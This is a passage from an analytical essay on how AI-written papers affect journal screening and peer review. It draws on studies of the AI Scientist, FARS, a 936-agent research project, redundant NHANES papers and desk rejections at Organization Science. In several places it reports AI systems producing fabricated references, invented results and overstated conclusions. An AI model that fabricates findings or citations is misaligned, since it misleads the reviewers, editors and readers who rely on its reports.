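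An earlier, better-known result looks weaker on inspection. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, a system called the AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR 2025. Its makers had submitted three papers and only one was accepted, while the workshop accepts about 70% of submissions. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, called the papers "okay but not great". They contained invented references and duplicated figures. The system could produce a passable paper in 15 hours for about $140.

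Published successes also tend to leave out the attempts that never became papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research ideas given to AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written work.

### 936 agents, 936 studies

Agents look better, at least at first, in the most recent large test, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026 and Maier (2026) summarizes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's work and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or probed small open language models, so an agent could check any result by rerunning the experiment.

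The team compared 202 of the studies with matched human preprints from the same months. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor and 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. On a quick reading, these scores suggest that agents are now careful but slightly unimaginative.

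The judges, however, were two Gemini models reading the text, not human experts. In the same project, all 21 text-only AI judging setups failed a basic check using papers with scrambled words, so it is hard to put much weight on differences of a few tenths of a point. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

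A comparison of content gives much stronger evidence that the agents' work was less novel. The team set the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without erasing old ones) against 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The human papers also proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76% of cases, compared with 11% for the agents' studies. Part of this gap comes from the choice of papers, since the human ones had already passed review and the agents' had not, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

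The project also documented flaws in the agents' work. When one agent turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's headline conclusion. Referees who read only the text objected to 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the absence of a significant effect as proof that there was none, a mistake that human authors also make. The agents' studies used real data and their arithmetic was mostly correct, but their conclusions often did not hold up.

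### Weak papers that journals have published

Researchers generated all of the papers above as tests, but medical journals have published weak papers. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, examinations and laboratory results from people across the United States, and anyone can download the data. That makes it easy to pick one factor, such as a diet score, and one disease, and report whether they are associated. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about large numbers of such papers in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*.

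*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts how many papers using the survey repeat each other. The researchers started with 15,597 papers published between January 2021 and July 2025 that mention the survey. They removed papers on the separate Korean survey, searched the remaining titles for 217 factors and 162 outcomes, and found 3,465 papers that used them. Of these, 411 (12%) were redundant, meaning that they examined the same factor and outcome in the same national population as another paper. Several covered the link between an "oxidative balance score" and chronic kidney disease.

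The researchers counted topics, not AI-written text, so the redundancy does not prove that a language model wrote any given paper. Open data and a simple template would have produced some of the redundancy without AI. Matching by title also misses factors that were not on the list, and it may count a paper as redundant even if it used different survey years or a better method. But in January 2026 NCHS (2026), the US agency that releases the data, reported concern about an exponential rise in NHANES studies and about low-quality work encouraged by freely available data and new AI tools.

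Repeating an analysis on the same data produces an unimportant paper at best, and the template also produces false findings. Suchak and colleagues point out that the single-factor papers avoid correcting for the number of tests. The lists in the redundancy study allow 217 × 162 = 35,154 pairings of a factor with a disease. If no factor had anything to do with any disease, about 1,760 would still look significant at the usual 5% level. An author who tries pairings until one works, or a hundred authors who each try a few, will send journals correctly calculated papers whose findings are noise. A reviewer of one such paper can't know how many pairings were tried before it.

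Fabricated references are a smaller problem, and easier to count. A language model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a paper that does not exist. Sixteen of the 282 FARS reviews (5.7%) mentioned fabricated references, and 13 of those 16 also recorded a formal violation, even though FARS has a step that checks its citations. This rate for one system doesn't carry over to a conference where most authors wrote or at least read their own papers. A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked the reference list, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper, but the results may be fine. The problem also disappears once authors look up their references before submitting. Bichler and Gopal note that weak manuscripts now arrive with citations that pass automated checks.

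### Proofs that are correct and important

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have produced work in 2026 that any journal would want. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a project by mathematicians to extract a readable argument from an AI-produced proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than a century. A proof checker, a program that tests every logical step, has verified the proof, but nobody understands it yet.

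A referee for such a paper no longer has to look for errors, which normally takes most of the time. The referee still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and to work out what can be learned from the proof. Checking the match takes effort. Torres mentions an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, a central problem in theoretical computer science, in which the version for the proof checker Lean does not fully match the theorem as stated.

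AI papers, then, are not inherently weak. Easy and complete checking probably explains much of the difference. A system looking for a proof can discard a thousand failed attempts and submit the one that passes. No equivalent check exists for the claim that a training method works in general, or that a diet score protects the kidneys. The closest is to rerun the code, and when the agents in the 936-agent project did that, they found many of the problems that reading had missed.

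Such proofs are too few to add much to anyone's review load. If they became common, a theory venue would be in the last row of the table. It would have a better program than ever but reject most of the strong papers it received.

### Which models these results describe

Every assessment of this kind describes particular models at a particular time.

| Assessment | Models | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
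| AI Scientist at an ICLR 2025 workshop (Scientific American) | Existing models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o | Workshop reviewers | 1 of 3 accepted |
| Six systems on award-winning topics (Gaddipati and colleagues) | Mainly GPT-4o and o3-mini | AI reviewers, then researchers | 10 of 37 accepted, then mostly rated reject |
| FARS (Tang and colleagues) | Models available in February 2026 | Volunteer researchers with access to the code | Mean 3.17, with 6 needed |
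| 936 agents (Maier) | About two-thirds ran on Claude models | Two Gemini models | More rigorous than human preprints, slightly less novel |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, two years before Gaddipati and colleagues published their results, so the 59% figure doesn't show how current agents perform. Such lags are common, though this one is unusually long. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 pieces of published evidence on generative AI, found a median model age of 281 days, with the middle half between 75 and 478 days.

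Tang and colleagues provide one rough measure of how fast agent-written papers have improved. They ran the same AI reviewer over papers from seven systems. Papers by the original AI Scientist of 2024 averaged 2.29 out of 10, and those by FARS averaged 5.00. The makers of FARS ran the comparison, and the AI reviewer was lenient, since human reviewers gave FARS a per-paper average of 3.23. Still, a gap of 2.7 points in about two years is large. Experts reviewing papers by today's best agents would probably find fewer invented results than the FARS reviewers did.

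It is less clear that they would find more important ones. FARS scored lowest on contribution in February, and the 936 agents trailed human authors on novelty in the autumn. The two assessments used different systems, topics and judges. The NHANES findings won't go out of date in the same way, because they describe papers that journals have already published.

### What kind of paper the congestion models add

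In the model by Bergstrom and Gross, the extra papers are finished manuscripts that authors had been holding back. In the worked example with the halved cost, they are about 0.27 standard deviations below the average manuscript in quality, and the papers the journal already received are about 0.5 above it. The extra papers are ordinary, somewhat weaker human papers, closest to the sound but unimportant kind, although a single quality score cannot distinguish a correct but trivial paper from an interesting but wrong one.

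The model is too optimistic about fabricated papers. It assumes that a weak paper gets a weak score apart from random error, but someone who invents results can invent good ones. In the version where everyone submits and the journal accepts a fifth of papers, a paper one standard deviation below average has a 1.4% chance of acceptance. If invented results lift its review score by two standard deviations, the chance rises to 42%, which gives its author good reason to submit it despite knowing that it is worthless.

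When papers are sound but unimportant, the model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but can mislead an editor about the remedy. Bichler and Gopal show that judging significance better becomes more valuable, relative to checking correctness better, as the ratio of unimportant to flawed submissions rises. That ratio is 2.5 to 1 in the FARS-like mix above. If a venue received that mix and spent all its money on detecting fabrication, it would be addressing the smaller problem, though fabrication may embarrass it more.

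Both kinds can also do harm that does not show in the accepted papers. In Bichler and Gopal's model, extra submissions lengthen the wait for a decision, and the less capable genuine authors go elsewhere. The average quality of the journal's remaining genuine authors rises, so an editor who watches only the journal's averages would see an improvement. But the total amount of good work falls, because the authors who left have less reason to put effort into substance.

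The expert reviews above also cover only agent-written papers in machine learning. Much of the growth in submissions probably consists of AI-drafted papers by people who did their own research, and these may be shelved manuscripts that have become worth finishing. Evidence on these papers comes mostly from editors' decisions, such as the high desk-rejection rates for heavily AI-written submissions at *Organization Science*.

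## How editors screen papers when good writing is cheap

Editors often take only a few minutes to decide whether to desk-reject a paper. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025), a simulation of business-school publishing, describes editors who read the title, abstract and cover letter, and sometimes skim the introduction and methods. They judge whether the paper fits the journal and looks clear, new and competent. Business and management journals desk-reject 40–70% of submissions. In medicine, a desk rejection takes about 11 days on average, and 62% come within a week, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026).

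Editors can judge fit from an abstract, but not quality. They look instead for things that usually accompany quality, such as clear sentences, numbers that agree between text and tables, and a reference list that suggests some reading. These were fairly good clues because they took work, and the work was harder for someone with little to report. Economists call such a clue a signal, and it separates good candidates from bad ones only as long as the bad ones find it too hard to imitate.

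Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are strong, and its reviewers can handle 400. When careful writing takes effort, perhaps 80% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones are carefully written. An editor who sends out only the carefully written papers passes on 160 strong papers and 240 weak ones. If a language model then gives every paper careful prose, and the editor has no other way to tell them apart, the 400 sent out will include about 80 strong ones on average. Reviewers do as much work as before but see half as many strong papers.

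### What a first screen is worth

Bergstrom and Gross add an editor to their model of an elite journal. The editor forms a quick impression of each paper, equal to its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σD, and sends out only papers above some threshold. Reviewers' scores alone decide which of these the journal accepts. The editor chooses the threshold that maximizes the average quality of accepted papers. The standard deviation of reviewers' errors, σY, grows with their load. It equals 0.25 plus the square root of the share of all manuscripts under review, so it is 1.25 if every manuscript goes to reviewers and 0.75 if a quarter do.

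In the cases they computed, desk rejection made everyone better off. Reviewers had fewer papers to read, readers got better papers, and fewer authors wasted effort on hopeless submissions. The gains were smaller when the editor's impression was less accurate (σD = 2 instead of 1).

A simplified version shows how much depends on that accuracy. Every author submits, the journal publishes a fifth of all submissions, and the editor rejects half of all submissions at the desk. Reviewers start with an error variance of 1. They can either review the remaining papers as before or use the time saved to review them better, which halves that variance.

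| Editor's first look | Average accepted quality, reviews as before | Average accepted quality, saved time spent on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No desk rejection | 0.99 | No time saved |
| As accurate as a reviewer (σD = 1) | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Twice a reviewer's error (σD = 2) | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Draws lots | 0.68 | 0.79 |

An editor with twice a reviewer's error can halve the review load with almost no loss in the quality of accepted papers, and quality improves if reviewers use the saved time well. An editor who chooses at random lowers quality more than the whole feedback loop did in the earlier worked example, where accepted quality fell from 1.07 to 0.94. A first screen can therefore be quite rough and still be useful, as long as it is better than chance.

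In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the editor chooses how much to reject, and so would never use a screen that makes the journal worse. A real editor who has run out of reviewers may have to use one. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that declined to review a paper because submissions had outgrown its reviewing capacity, with no comment on the paper's quality. If editors choose which papers get such a letter by order of arrival, they are in effect rejecting papers at random.

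Competition between journals, however, pushes editors to desk-reject fewer papers. When several journals share a pool of reviewers, the journal that requests a review gets its full benefit, but tiring the reviewer hurts all of them. Bergstrom and Gross model this with a version of Cournot's classic model of rival producers, and conclude that each journal will desk-reject less than would be best for all of them together. So a journal with plenty of reviewers may screen too little, while one that has run out may have to screen papers without good evidence of their quality.

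### When ambition becomes cheap too

An editor who no longer trusts prose as a sign of quality can look at a paper's scope, such as how many experiments and data sets it includes or how general its theorem is. AI also makes it easier to broaden a paper's scope, and Achim works out the consequences.

Each researcher in the model knows how good their research is and decides how much the paper will attempt, which Achim calls its scope. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces in advance how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want their work reviewed because review turns a private claim into knowledge that others can rely on. The editor tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from a limited number of reviewer hours.

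An hour of review establishes more when the research is good, so the editor wants to favor strong researchers. Weak researchers could get the same treatment by submitting an equally ambitious paper. They hold back only if the extra effort of producing it is at least as great as the benefit to them. This extra effort lets the editor use a paper's scope to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and AI reduces it.

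In Achim's running example, the effort a paper takes rises with the square of its scope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper of scope 1 takes 1 unit of effort, a paper of scope 2 takes 4, and a weak researcher would gain 3 units by passing for a strong one. Imitation takes 3 extra units of effort, so it isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts all effort to a quarter, the editor has to ask strong researchers for a scope of 3.6 to keep it that way, and if AI cuts effort to a tenth, a scope of 5.6. Reviewing at a given depth takes time roughly in proportion to scope, so each of these papers uses 1.8 or 2.8 times as many reviewer hours as a paper of scope 2. Achim proves that if the effort keeps falling, no fixed number of hours is enough to keep the same distance between strong and weak researchers.

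The editor can also give up some of that distance by treating the two groups more alike. This saves reviewer time, but more of that time goes to weaker research. Beyond some level of technology, even the best mix of these responses produces no more verified knowledge from the same hours, and often produces less.

Reviewers make the loss larger because they volunteer fewer hours when each hour contributes less to science. The size of this effect depends on how much knowledge extra hours yield. If 10% more hours would yield 5% more knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the drop in hours makes the loss about a third larger.

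The decline in verified knowledge can stop once the editor treats everyone alike, because there is then nothing left to imitate, and making papers easier to produce does no further damage. But if reviewers can check strong research faster in an ambitious form than in a modest one, the editor still has reason to treat the groups differently, and verified knowledge keeps falling as papers become easier to produce.

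None of this happens if the editor can see quality directly. In that case, the same progress raises verified knowledge and reviewer hours, or at worst leaves them unchanged. The number of researchers in the model is also fixed and each has one project, so the harm doesn't come from a flood of papers, and a journal could suffer it without any extra submissions.

Achim doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, and no data yet show that any field has passed it. The result also assumes that AI reduces the work of producing papers but not of checking them. Achim shows that tools that save reviewer time and more accurate desk screening both increase the amount of verified knowledge, and that better screening becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce. The model may overestimate editors, because it assumes they can usually spot elaborate but worthless papers at the desk. That may become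 harder when AI makes polished writing easy to produce.

### 6,957 submissions to one journal

The most detailed evidence on whether editors still have that skill comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Its four authors are all editors at the journal, and one is the editor-in-chief. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a detector that scores how pervasive AI writing is in each one, from 0% to 100%.

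Submissions were 42% higher in the two years ending in November 2025 than in the previous two, compared with a 20% rise during the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of submissions with little or no AI text fell after ChatGPT appeared, so papers with more AI text account for more than the whole increase. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing.

A paper at this journal passes a plagiarism check and then goes to a deputy editor, who knows the broad subfield. If it survives, a senior editor closer to the topic can still reject it before any reviewer sees it. An author's best realistic hope for a first submission is an invitation to revise and resubmit. Papers submitted after ChatGPT's release fared as follows:

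| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI doesn't seem to hurt a paper's prospects, and the difference in invitations to revise between the first two rows could be due to chance. Above 30%, prospects get steadily worse. Papers that scored over 70% made up 10% of submissions, 6% of the papers that reached reviewers and 3% of the invitations to revise.

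The 3.2% figure is probably a little too low. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 46 had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because the journal had not finished with them, compared with only 97 of 1,550 in the lowest band. Among reviewed papers with a decision, 15% of the heavily AI-written ones were invited to revise, against 23% of those with little AI text. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so most of the difference arose at the editors' first screen.

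Almost none of this writing has reached print. Nearly all the abstracts the journal has published since 2021 score under 15%, and a few score between 15% and 30%. But publication takes so long that most papers submitted in 2025 could not have appeared yet.

This protection required many more people. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, which kept the number of papers per deputy editor and per reviewer about level and lowered it for senior editors. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, many of which they will reject. The board grew faster than submissions, so AI may not explain all of the expansion. All of these editors are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired".

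They also asked why authors submit so many weak papers. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. After ChatGPT's release, 48 of these schools increased their yearly submissions to *Organization Science* by about one paper per school more than 48 similar schools that had not reacted to the ranking. The entire difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The measure of incentives is crude, but the pattern fits the idea that authors submit more when their employers count papers.

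### Why heavily AI-written papers fail

The journal's rejection rates could mean that AI makes papers worse, that authors with weak papers use more AI, or that editors dislike the style of AI writing. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but it offers some clues.

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the journal's decisions to a statistically significant degree, while readability still did. Heavy AI text may therefore be more a sign of a certain type of author than a cause of worse papers. This comparison can only use people who submitted several papers with different amounts of AI text, so it could miss a moderate effect. Editors who know an author's name may also treat all of that author's papers alike. Either way, the journal has the same extra work, but rejecting papers for a high AI score would partly punish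 authors for the type of author they are.

Writing style explains little of why editors desk-reject papers with more AI text more often. AI abstracts were harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, though they also used less passive voice and fewer hedges. Average readability in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. But improving readability by one standard deviation lowered the chance of desk rejection by only 2 or 3 percentage points, while going from no AI text to all AI text raised it by 19 to 30 points, depending on what else the analysis held constant.

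Gartenberg and colleagues think editors seldom recognized the AI text and simply judged the papers weak. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for 2025, when many academics had learned to spot the style. If editors did recognize it, some rejections reflect suspicion of the prose and are weaker evidence about the quality of the research.

The detector also limits what the study can show. Pangram gave nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT a low score, which suggests that false alarms are rare. Among 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high throughout, but some with human-looking abstracts had heavily AI-written bodies. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline sections and find better phrasing, revised the result extensively by hand, and got a score of 8.8%. Their findings therefore describe papers whose authors left the AI's prose mostly unchanged.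 Pangram also supplied research credits and technical support for the study.

Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were 32 percentage points more likely to get a desk rejection than other teams with the same AI score and readability. Using AI did not narrow this gap, although authors who write in a second language might have expected to benefit from it most. The journal's records can't show whether editors rejected some good papers because their framing was unfamiliar. Having experts review a sample of the desk-rejected papers would show how many strong papers the first screen loses, but nobody has done this.

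### Complex prose as a warning sign

The preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues covers many more fields but has a cruder measure of quality. They checked which preprints posted from 2023 on had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They measured how complex the writing was by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers that their detector did not flag, but with a worse chance among those it did.

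The reversal appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. It also appeared when reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, served as the measure of quality. Promotional language showed the same pattern.

In a human-written paper, complex prose may come from difficult, technical content. A language model writes complex prose about anything, so among flagged papers complexity may partly measure how much of the model's text the author left unchanged. That would fit the results at *Organization Science*, where the most heavily AI-written papers did worst. But the two studies' results differ for human writing. At *Organization Science*, the papers that passed desk review were slightly easier to read than the rest in every AI band, including the lowest. Complexity may be a good sign in some fields and a mild handicap in others, so editors should be wary of drawing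 a general rule from either result.

Dense, promotional prose is probably still a bad sign for now, and an editor could treat it as one. But authors can easily avoid it by asking the model for plain English, and the models described in both studies have since improved a good deal. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors who lose confidence in writing to rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would be understandable, since AI can't make a reputation easier to build, but unknown authors would lose much of what they gain from writing better English.

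### If the desk has to absorb everything

Jiang's simulation starts by assuming that journals handle extra submissions by rejecting more papers at the desk, which keeps the number under review roughly constant. It follows 30,000 business-school researchers for six years, the usual time before a tenure decision. Each writes two papers a year and submits them to a pool of 100 journals in three tiers. If submissions grow by a factor of L, the desk-rejection rate rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)/L. When submissions double, the rate rises from 70% to 85% at top journals and from 30% to 65% at those in the lowest tier.

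| Submissions, relative to the start | Desk rejection at top journals | Papers accepted per researcher in six years | Of which in top journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 4.55 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 85% | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.95 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.08 | 0.21 |

In another version of the simulation, a tenth of the researchers use AI to write 20 papers a year each. They end up with 35 accepted papers apiece, while everyone else has 3.5. The simulated papers don't differ in quality, so desk rejection is random and researchers who submit more papers get more accepted. *Organization Science* has so far avoided this because its editors passed heavily AI-written papers much less often than others.

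The simulation also understates the editors' task. Rejected authors resubmit at once, but the formula doesn't account for resubmissions. In the version with prolific AI users, desk rejections over six years rise from about 854,000 to 3.1 million, or 3.6 times as many, although researchers write only 1.9 times as many papers. The journals also accept 48% more papers in total, even though Jiang meant to hold their capacity fixed. To keep reviewers' work constant, editors would have to reject an even larger share than the formula gives. Jiang warns against reading the results as forecasts, and the assumption of a tenfold gain in output is extreme. But the effect of resubmission doesn't depend on that assumption, because each extra rejection sends a paper to another editor.

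### AI as the first reader

Editors could hand some of the screening to AI. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* proposes a system that returns unready manuscripts to their authors before anyone invites a reviewer. Whether the system works depends on how well an AI score separates weak papers from good ones.

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a commercial system called AIPR on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. The underlying model's knowledge ended before the conference announced its decisions, so it could not have memorized them. The system scored each paper out of 100. A randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time.

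It did best with the weakest papers. Of the 59 papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, the conference had rejected 53. Among 1,000 submissions at the conference's actual acceptance rate of 27%, the same cutoff would flag about 270, of which the conference would have accepted about 11. An editor who desk-rejected those papers would cut the review load by a quarter but lose 4% of the papers that reviewers would have accepted.

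That is a good trade-off, but there are reasons for caution. Georgantas owns AIPR, although the analysis plan was public before the test and the data are available. The sample left out papers that the conference had desk-rejected or that authors had withdrawn, which are the ones a first screen mainly has to catch. On a subset of 100 papers, a one-paragraph request to the same model did nearly as well (80% against 87%, a difference that could be chance). Authors can make such a request too and revise until the score goes up, whereas those in this sample had no reason to write for this screen.

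The system also gave high scores to weak papers when their contribution was unimportant, or when finding the defect required running the experiment or working through the proof. These are the most worrying mistakes, because much of the output of FARS, the automated research system, consisted of sound but unimportant papers and invented results. An AI screen based only on the text can therefore be misled by polished writing, as an editor can.

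Names may also mislead a language model that screens papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited language models acting as editors of a leading science journal, making desk-reject decisions on papers that carried an author's name and institution. It found that prestige outweighed merit in those decisions. Removing the names before the model sees the paper is an easy precaution.

A subtler danger arises when many journals use the same screen. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the points that reviewers raised about papers from the Nature family of journals, and found that two AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of points, while two humans overlapped on only 3.1%. Human editors make different mistakes, so a good paper that one misjudges has a fair chance with the next. If they all consult similar models, the paper may be misjudged everywhere.

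Even a good AI screen improves only what it tests for. Bichler and Gopal model one that removes some of the unimportant papers before an editor sees them, while the rest wait in a queue. If M papers join the queue each month and the journal can handle μ, the average wait is 1/(μ − M) months. When the journal can handle 100 papers and 90 arrive, screening out 10 cuts the wait in half. But the screen has no effect on flawed papers, so the share of endorsed papers that are correct doesn't change, and readers have no more reason to trust them.

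### Where the screen holds and where it leaks

The first screen still works at *Organization Science*, a selective journal that was able to enlarge its board. Elsewhere the evidence is mostly anecdotal and more mixed. In the journal editors' panel *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Albert reported more incoherent or unsuitable papers and quicker rejections, but couldn't say whether AI was the cause. Such papers take time to reject but are easy to recognize. Another panelist, Hswen, worried instead about papers that look credible but contain little. The panel did not agree on any general effect on quality.

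Some credible-looking AI-written papers are getting past editors. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026), a journal editor who also reviews for other journals, describes receiving three requests within two months to review papers that were largely AI-written. All three came from reputable journals that required authors to disclose AI use, and none of the disclosures was complete. Munger judged the papers by how they read, without a detector, and three papers is a small sample. Still, the editors took no action when Munger told them about the problem.

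An editor can also question authors about their own paper. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who asked authors basic questions, such as what problem their paper addresses, what a symbol stands for, and where the text supports a claim in the abstract. The authors could not answer. Someone who did the research can answer without preparation, even if a program wrote the prose. The questions therefore take more effort for someone who didn't do the research, as writing a polished paper used to. But questioning authors takes an editor longer than skimming an abstract, and authors can get help from a model if the questions come by email.

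This evidence suggests that editors' first screen still works, at least at journals that can find more editors, but it takes more and more editorial work. At some journals that can't find more editors or don't try, it is beginning to let through papers it should stop. Nobody has measured how accurately editors select papers, because journals don't count the good ones they reject at the desk. If submissions keep growing by 20% a year, as they have at Elsevier, a journal that wants to keep each editor's workload constant will have to double its board about every four years.

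## Who reviews the extra papers

A paper that passes the editor's first screen needs reviewers, and most reviewers are also authors. A venue's reviewer capacity depends on how many people know the subject well enough, what share of them agree when asked, and how many papers each will read. When existing authors write more papers, the venue gets more reviewing work but no more reviewers, whereas new authors can eventually review.

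Suppose 1,000 researchers each write one paper a year, and each paper needs three reviews. Half of them review six papers a year each, which is exactly enough. The number of papers then triples, either because 2,000 newcomers join the field or because the same researchers use AI to write three papers each. Newcomers have less experience, so only a quarter of them review.

| | Papers | Reviews needed | Reviews available | Reviews per paper |
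|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Three times as many authors | 3,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 2 |
| Three papers per author | 3,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1 |

The newcomers supply half of the extra reviews that their papers need. The existing authors' extra papers come with none.

Bergstrom and Gross's model includes a version in which everyone submits. In that version, if the venue keeps its 200 places and the added papers are as good as the old ones, tripling the number of authors raises the average quality of accepted papers from 0.99 to 1.23, because the venue has more papers to choose from and loses only one review in three. Tripling the number of papers per author gives the venue just as many papers to choose from, but the average falls to 0.97 because one review per paper is too few for the venue to make use of the larger choice. The average is lower still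 if authors' third papers are weaker than their first.

Submission counts alone can't show which kind of growth a venue has. But author and reviewer counts from two venues show that most of their authors didn't review. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and 17,886 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each. If every author had reviewed, each would have written a little over one. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues counted 11,887 authors since 2021 and 2,519 reviewers. Not all of the others could review competently, since many are presumably students or specialists who contributed one technique. AI may also shrink the teams behind papers. If a researcher has an agent do the work of three co-authors, the paper brings one potential reviewer instead of four.

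### More invitations for each review

The longest recent record of how often reviewers accept journals' invitations comes from ScholarOne, a submission system owned by Silverchair. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Silverchair (2026) reports the same trend as a rise in invitations per review, from 2.3 to 4.5, but dates the later figure to 2025. An earlier projection, repeated in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, was 3.6 invitations per review by 2025.

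Over the same period, ScholarOne's reviewer pool grew by 54% and invitations more than doubled. Each person in the pool received about 30% more invitations but agreed to about a third fewer reviews, so editors obtained roughly as many reviews at the end as at the start.

There is no shortage of potential reviewers. The editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Complex Networks* argues in *Peer Review at Capacity* (2026) that the problem "is not simply that science has too few potential reviewers", and that editors may settle for available referees over ideal ones. Silverchair likewise sees a "targeting problem" on top of weak motivation. In its data, editors get the most acceptances from people they already have a relationship with. *Editor Fatigue*, by Franceschet, Lucas and colleagues, found a similar pattern in almost 1,500 invitations from the *Canadian Journal of Political Science* between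 2017 and 2020. People were more likely to accept if the editors knew them personally or if they lived in Canada.

This suggests one reason why people accept a smaller share of review invitations as the load grows. Editors first ask the people they know, who can review only so many papers. After that, they have to ask people they know less well, who are more likely to refuse, so each further paper takes more invitations than the last.

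Refusals and unanswered invitations also delay reviews. Silverchair calculates that editors wait a combined 407 days on them for every 100 invitations sent. At a 22% acceptance rate, that is about 18 days of waiting for each review obtained, though editors can overlap the waits by inviting several people at once. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) analyzes about 551,000 invitations, of which 18% were accepted, 45% were declined and 37% were never answered.

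Reviewers were becoming harder to find long before ChatGPT. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017) found that at six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of review invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI drafting adds to the number of papers that need reviewers, but these data don't isolate its effect on people's willingness to review.

Journals seem to have coped mainly by sending a smaller share of submissions out for review. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that desk rejections on ScholarOne grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions grew 43%. His ratios of desk rejections to acceptances imply that acceptances grew only about 17%.

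Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, is most worried about small journals, many of which have part-time editors and little administrative support. Journals with fewer than 15 submissions in the first quarter of 2025 received 81% more a year later, compared with 20% more at journals with over 1,500. Part of that gap is probably a statistical artifact, because some journals fell below 15 only in an unusually quiet quarter and would have bounced back anyway. Even so, a real increase of half that size would be hard for a journal with one part-time editor and a short list of acquaintances to ask for reviews.

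Conferences recruit reviewers more easily than journals, because they ask people once to join a committee. In a survey of 120 software-engineering researchers, *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), respondents declined journal requests far more often than conference requests. Those who turned down conferences were mostly established academics, who don't need the recognition of another committee seat. A conference can therefore fill its committee but still lack the most experienced reviewers.

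### Recruiting 28,000 people in a year

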